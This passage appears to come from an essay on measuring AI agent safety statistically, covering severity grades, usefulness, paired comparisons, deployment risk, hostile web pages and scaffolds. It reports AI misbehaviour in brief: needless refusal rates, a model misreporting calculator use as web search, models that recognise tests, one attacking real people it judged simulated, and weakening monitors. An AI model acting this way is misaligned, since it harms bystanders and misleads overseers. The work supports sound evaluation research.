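Severity levels grade harm without assigning it a dollar value. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades each run from 0 to 6 by its worst action, based on whether the action was reversible, affected other people or gave someone new access. The top level is for chains of increasingly harmful actions. In one test, a defense reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at the top two levels rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the remaining attacks became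 more dangerous, but there were only 50 runs with the defense and 50 without it. If the defense had no effect, at least three of the four severe runs would still occur with it about 31% of the time. Averaging the levels would also be a mistake because they are only ranks, and a level 4 action is not necessarily twice as bad as a level 2 action.

The most practical solution is a separate score for each class of harm. An evaluator could report that 99% of runs involve no unsafe action and 99.95% involve no irreversible one, and set a limit for each. The evaluator then doesn't have to weigh harm to emails against harm to databases, and can calculate both scores from the same runs.

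### An agent that does nothing

An agent can score 1 by refusing every request, and it could be safe on every BARC-Bench task by always stopping to ask the user. Readers therefore need a measure of usefulness alongside the safety score, but Lin and colleagues don't report how often their agents completed the work.

*AeroCopilotBench* checks for this by including a task only if a program that ends it without touching any controls scores zero for achieving the goals. It also reports safety separately from success, which further distinguishes the two similar models. Gemini-3.5-flash broke a safety rule in about one of its 219 runs and qwen3.7-max in about 21. However, gemini-3.5-flash left 40% of its runs safe but unfinished, compared with 32% for qwen3.7-max, and an unfinished procedure can also be dangerous in an aircraft emergency. Safety and usefulness don't always conflict, though. Across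 all twelve models, 276 of the 296 runs that broke a safety rule also failed to complete the task.

Asif and colleagues test for excessive caution with matched pairs of tasks. In one version, a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant without approval. In the other, the recipient is a colleague who is allowed to see it. Claude Opus 4.6 was unsafe in 4% of the attacks but completed only 74% of the permitted versions. Llama-3.3-70B was unsafe in 7% and completed 98%.

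Which model is better depends on how common attacks are. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were attacks, Llama-3.3-70B would cause about three more unsafe runs and complete about 24,000 more legitimate tasks. The second figure may be too high. The benchmark also reports that Llama-3.3-70B needlessly refused 9% of the permitted versions, but its reported completion and refusal rates add up to more than 100%, which the benchmark's own definitions don't allow. If the refusal rate is right, the model completed at most 91% of the permitted versions, and its advantage falls to about 17,000 tasks.

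Combining safety and usefulness into one number again requires an exchange rate between them. Asif and colleagues multiply the share of legitimate tasks completed by the share of attacks that did not lead to an unsafe action, and take the square root. An agent that does nothing gets zero, as it should. But GPT-4.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (85.5 versus 83.1 out of 100), although it was unsafe in 15% of attacks, nearly four times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Reporting safety and usefulness separately lets each user decide how to trade them off. Sometimes no trade-off is needed, as when GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.6 on both measures.

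### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents' average scores often have wide margins of error because tasks differ so much in difficulty. If both agents attempt the same tasks, most of that variation cancels out. For each task t, the evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's:

D_t = S_A,t − S_B,t

The mean of these differences is the same as the difference between the two means, but its standard error is usually much smaller. Suppose two agents attempt 72 tasks, each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between their scores is 0.8. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of

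√(0.4² + 0.4²) ÷ √72 = 0.067

With pairing, it is

√(0.4² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ √72 = 0.030

A gap of 0.1 between the agents is 1.5 standard errors in the first calculation and 3.4 in the second, which is paired, so only the paired comparison gives convincing evidence that the agents differ.

Pairing made a large difference in *OpenGameEval*, where 13 models made 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. The separate 95% intervals overlapped for all 78 pairs of models, but paired comparisons showed a significant difference for 34. About four would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good, and 15 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *OpenGameEval* tested capability, but the same method works for safety scores.

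Two agents with similar average scores can behave differently on individual tasks. The averages of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were 0.1 percentage points apart in the same benchmark, but their success rates differed significantly on 17 tasks, with Claude ahead on about half of them and Gemini on the others. When Turkel and colleagues simulated pairs of identical models, fewer than one task per pair, on average, showed a significant difference.

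To get a margin of error for the mean difference, the evaluator can resample whole tasks:

1. Draw 72 tasks at random from the 72, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every run of both agents on each task drawn.
3. Calculate the mean difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual runs instead of whole tasks treats five runs of one task as five different tasks. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which had 15 tasks with five runs each, intervals based on whole tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those based on individual runs.

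Evaluators resample tasks to judge which agent would do better on other tasks of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from performance on the test tasks themselves. If a company cares only about the 20 jobs it tested, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that only the variation between runs then matters, so the evaluator should resample runs within each task.

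Neither kind of resampling works if no run of either agent was unsafe, because every resample gives a difference of zero. In that case, the evaluator can only report the upper limit from the rule of three for each agent.

Both agents also need the same judge, but the comparison can still be unfair if the judge makes more mistakes with one of them. Measures that require every run to be safe magnify these mistakes. Suppose two agents are perfectly safe, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the first agent's runs and 8% of the second's. If its mistakes are independent, the first agent would appear safe in all five runs on 90% of tasks, and the second on 66%. Li and colleagues checked their judge only on runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so its error rates for the other two models in BARC-Bench are unknown.

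The same likelihood cutoff can cover different shares of two agents' behavior, so using it for both isn't enough to make their scores comparable. Suppose agent A has a score of 0.95 and a covered probability of 0.90, while agent B has a score of 0.90 and a covered probability of 0.98. Agent A's overall chance of a safe run is then between 0.855 and 0.955, and agent B's is between 0.882 and 0.902, so agent B could be safer despite its lower score. The evaluator can find out which is safer by running both agents without a cutoff.

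## Carrying a score over from test tasks to real use

The probabilities in a safety score describe what an agent does on a given task. They don't cover which tasks people will give it, how people will phrase them, or what the agent will find when it opens a web page. A score can therefore be correct for a set of test tasks but a poor guide to how often the agent will act unsafely at a particular company.

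If D(t) is the share of runs that people spend on task t, and u(t) is the unsafe probability on that task, then

deployment risk = sum of D(t) × u(t) over all tasks t

Testing the agent measures u(t), but D(t) depends on the users. Suppose two companies use the same agent for three kinds of work:

| Work | Unsafe probability | Share of runs at company A | Share of runs at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
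| Summarizing documents | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Answering email | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Tidying folders | 12% | 2% | 50% |

The deployment risk is 0.5% at company A and 6.4% at company B, or 13 times as high. A benchmark that gave the three kinds of work equal weight would report 4.7%, which is wrong for both. If the evaluator publishes a separate score for each kind of work, each company can put its own shares into the formula, but the result won't account for work that the tests left out.

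Eshra and colleagues used artificial prompts to measure excessively long and repetitive answers. They say their probabilities apply to a model on a particular distribution of prompts and are not estimates of how common the behavior is in real use. Their results varied substantially between prompt distributions.

### How far wording moves the probability

People also phrase the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without any attempt to trick the models under test. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For two questions picked at random, they published the estimates for the original and for the riskiest rewrite:

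| Model | First question, original | First question, riskiest rewrite | Second question, original | Second question, riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimate by a factor of 10,000 on the first question and about two million on the second. The smallest values in the table are doubtful because importance sampling can miss harmful answers, so the true increases may be smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's increase from 0.0002 to 0.45 is more reliable because ordinary sampling can estimate both values. Some rewrites also change the request slightly, for example by replacing how the user could do something with how people do it in general, so wording may not explain the whole effect.

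Each rewrite in the table is the riskiest of 25, and a typical one probably changes the probability much less. But the riskiest wording can account for most of the average. If users chose each of the 26 wordings of the second question equally often, Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer at least 0.28 ÷ 26 = 1.1% of the time, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator who ran the original wording 104 times would almost certainly see no harmful answer. Running each of the 26 wordings four times would also take 104 runs, but would have at least a 73% chance of producing a harmful answer.

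These were single questions, but the wording of an agent's task prompt can vary in the same way. The evaluator can also sample the wording, using a different one for each run.

### Forecasting the riskiest question

No test set contains everything that users will ask, so Angell and colleagues forecast how risky the worst untested question will be. Let F(x) be the share of all possible questions with an unsafe probability of at most x. If users ask n questions drawn independently from the same pool, the chance that none of them exceeds x is F(x)ⁿ. Therefore

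chance that at least one question exceeds x = 1 − F(x)ⁿ

The evaluator estimates F from the questions already tested. If 0.5% of them have an unsafe probability above 0.1, then F(0.1) is 0.995. Among 200 new questions, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.1 is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. This is the chance of meeting a risky question, not of getting a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues tested the forecast by randomly splitting their 7,725 rewrites. They estimated F from 30% of them and used the other 70% as the unseen questions, and the forecasts were close to the actual results. But a random split puts rewrites of nearly every question in both groups, since the chance that all 25 rewrites of a question end up in the larger group is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of questions already used to estimate F, but it is much weaker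 evidence that the forecast works for new questions.

The formula is also unreliable beyond the range of the tested questions. If none of the roughly 2,300 rewrites in the smaller group had exceeded x, the estimate of F(x) would be 1 and the forecast would be zero for any number of new questions. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of the pool could still exceed x, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions does could be as high as 73%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the forecast, can fit a curve to the highest observed values and extend it, but this works only if the pattern continues beyond those values.

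### When the environment varies

Lin and colleagues treat the environment's reply to a given tool call as fixed. This makes a test repeatable, but real web pages, mailboxes and files change. Suppose an agent reads one web page per run, and 1% of pages carry hostile text that tries to make agents misbehave. If the agent scores 0.99 on clean pages and 0.2 on hostile ones, its overall score is

(0.99 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.2) = 0.982

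The share of unsafe runs has risen from 1% to 1.8%, although the overall score is still close to the score for clean pages. Of the unsafe runs, 45% involve a hostile page. The risk grows if the agent reads more pages. With 20 pages per run, 18% of runs will include at least one hostile page. If one is enough to lower the score to 0.2, the overall score drops to 0.85.

When the environment is random, its node in the tree of trajectories has several children instead of one. The weighted-mean rule still applies, with each reply weighted by its frequency. The likelihood cutoff should use only the probabilities of the model's own tokens. If it also included the environment's probabilities, every trajectory with a hostile page would appear about 100 times less likely, and the cutoff could remove many of the most dangerous runs.

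The 1% is the least reliable number in this calculation, because attackers decide where to put hostile text and will put more of it where it works. Publishing the two scores separately is better, because readers can then use their own estimate of the share of hostile pages, h, to calculate the overall score as 0.99 − 0.79 × h. If h is 5%, for example, the score is 0.95.

### The software around the model

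A score of 0.2 on hostile input is plausible for current agents. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, built 328 test cases from 76 office tasks and planted one attack in each, for example in an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. In July 2026 they ran every case once with each of 20 combinations of five models and four scaffolds, which supply the system instructions and manage permissions as well as connecting the model to its tools. The tasks, attacks and judging rules stayed the same throughout. Overall, 68% of the 6,560 runs were unsafe:

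| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unsafe in 44 more runs with Codex than with Claude Code. Zhou and colleagues could not judge 13 of the Claude Code runs and did not count them as unsafe. Even if all 13 had been unsafe, the Claude Code rate would have been 80.5%, well below the 89.9% with Codex. GPT-5.5's unsafe counts differ by at most six runs across scaffolds, which could easily be chance. So the effect of the scaffold depends on the model, and a score measured with one scaffold may not hold for another.

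Even the ranking of two models may depend on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unsafe 10 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro when both used Hermes, but 6 points less often when both used OpenClaw. The 6-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that it matters how an attack reaches the agent. They compared cases with the same task, method of persuasion and intended harm but different delivery methods. For the same agent, the unsafe rate varied by an average of 41 percentage points. But each rate comes from a single run, so it can only be 0% or 100%. Even if delivery makes no difference, two runs of an agent that is unsafe 68% of the time will have different outcomes 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44% of the time. The averages across all 20 combinations are better evidence. In five matched groups of cases, 32% of runs were unsafe when the attack came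 through a web page and 73% when it came through an add-on skill, though these groups cover only two tasks.

### Replaying past conversations

Evaluators can avoid estimating D(t) by taking their test inputs from real use, as OpenAI does in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model labels the replies, and the share labeled bad is the forecast of how often the new model will give bad replies after release.

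Scoring a sample of real user requests accounts for the distribution of inputs, which a per-task score leaves out. Requests appear in the sample about as often as users make them, and in the users' own words, so the average is already weighted by real use. Statistically, scoring the sample is the same as running each of many tasks once.

OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its forecasts with the rates it measured after each release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

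In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, or 92%, while OpenAI's existing test with deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to nearly 100%. Across all the tracked categories, which also include deceptive behavior such as lying about tool use, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

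Some forecasts were far off. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Over all 20 categories for that model, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked.

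The simulation also measures rare events poorly. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Because the simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, it also can't show whether a bad reply was a rare accident or the model's usual response to that request. An evaluator could find out by taking each conversation that produced a bad reply, rerunning it many times, and calculating its score.

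Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a third model was given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the third model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

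Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of how common a behavior is in chat. Williams and colleagues did not test public data for agents.

### Models that recognize tests

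A measured score predicts real behavior only if the agent acts the same way in tests and in use. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. This suspicion may not change a model's behavior, but if it is present in nearly all test runs, few runs show how the model acts without it.

Suppose an agent has a measured score of 0.99 and suspects it is being tested in 95% of its test runs. If all of those runs were safe, the score for the other 5% would be 0.8, because 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. If the agent rarely suspected a test in real use, its score there could be close to 0.8. Comparing runs with and without suspicion would help, but only 50 of every 1,000 runs would be without it. The agent may also suspect a test without writing it down, and the tasks that make it suspicious probably differ from the others.

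Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently decided, without valid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. A judge labeling runs for a safety score should therefore still mark such runs unsafe.

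Little is known about how much an agent's suspicion that it is being tested changes the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company said little or nothing about whether those choices were safer, or by how much.

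Tests are harder to recognize when their inputs come from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It identified many of the conventional tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

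A related problem is that judges that rely on an agent's written reasoning may become less reliable with newer models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the judge misses more violations with a new model than with the old one, the new model's score will rise even if its behavior is the same.

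### What to publish with a score

Readers can only tell whether a score applies to their own use if they know how the evaluator measured it. A published score should state:

- the configuration, including the exact model version, decoding settings, system prompt, scaffold version, tools, permissions and any guard that blocks actions
- the tasks, including where they came from, how the evaluator selected and worded them, and how often the environment was hostile, with a separate score for each kind of task
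- the judge, including its version, its rule for what counts as unsafe and its error rates on hand-labelled runs of the same agent
- the likelihood cutoff ε, or the fact that there was none
- the covered probability M
- the number of runs per task and the margin of error
- the dates of the runs

Zhou and colleagues list the release of each scaffold, the time limits and the dates of the runs (July 11 to 26, 2026). They state that their margins of error reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between repeated runs, which they could not measure because they ran each case only once.

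A score can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behavior often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A company still relying in December on a score from July should rerun at least some of the tasks with its current configuration.
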